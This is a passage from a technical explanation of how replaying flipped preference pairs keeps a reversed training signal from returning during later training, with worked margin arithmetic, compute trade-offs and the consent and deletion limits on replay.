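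Suppose the reversal left the margin at −3, later training raises it by 0.002 per step, and a replayed pair at full weight would lower it by 0.01. Without replay, the margin climbs from −3 to 0 in 1,500 steps. With one replayed pair per step, it stops climbing when 0.01 · σ(m) = 0.002, at a margin of about −1.4. If later training raises the margin twice as fast, it stops at about −0.4. If later training raises it by more than 0.01 per step, one replayed pair per step only slows the return, and the developer has to use more pairs to stop it.

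Replaying the pairs takes little compute when there are few of them, but they displace other examples if the training set can't grow. Including flipped pairs in every round could also make the model harsher in general, so the opposed preferences from the spillover test need checking each round.

A developer who reversed the pairs for legal reasons may not be able to use replay. If an annotator has revoked consent, the developer probably has to delete the pairs, and so can't keep training on them to keep their effect from returning.
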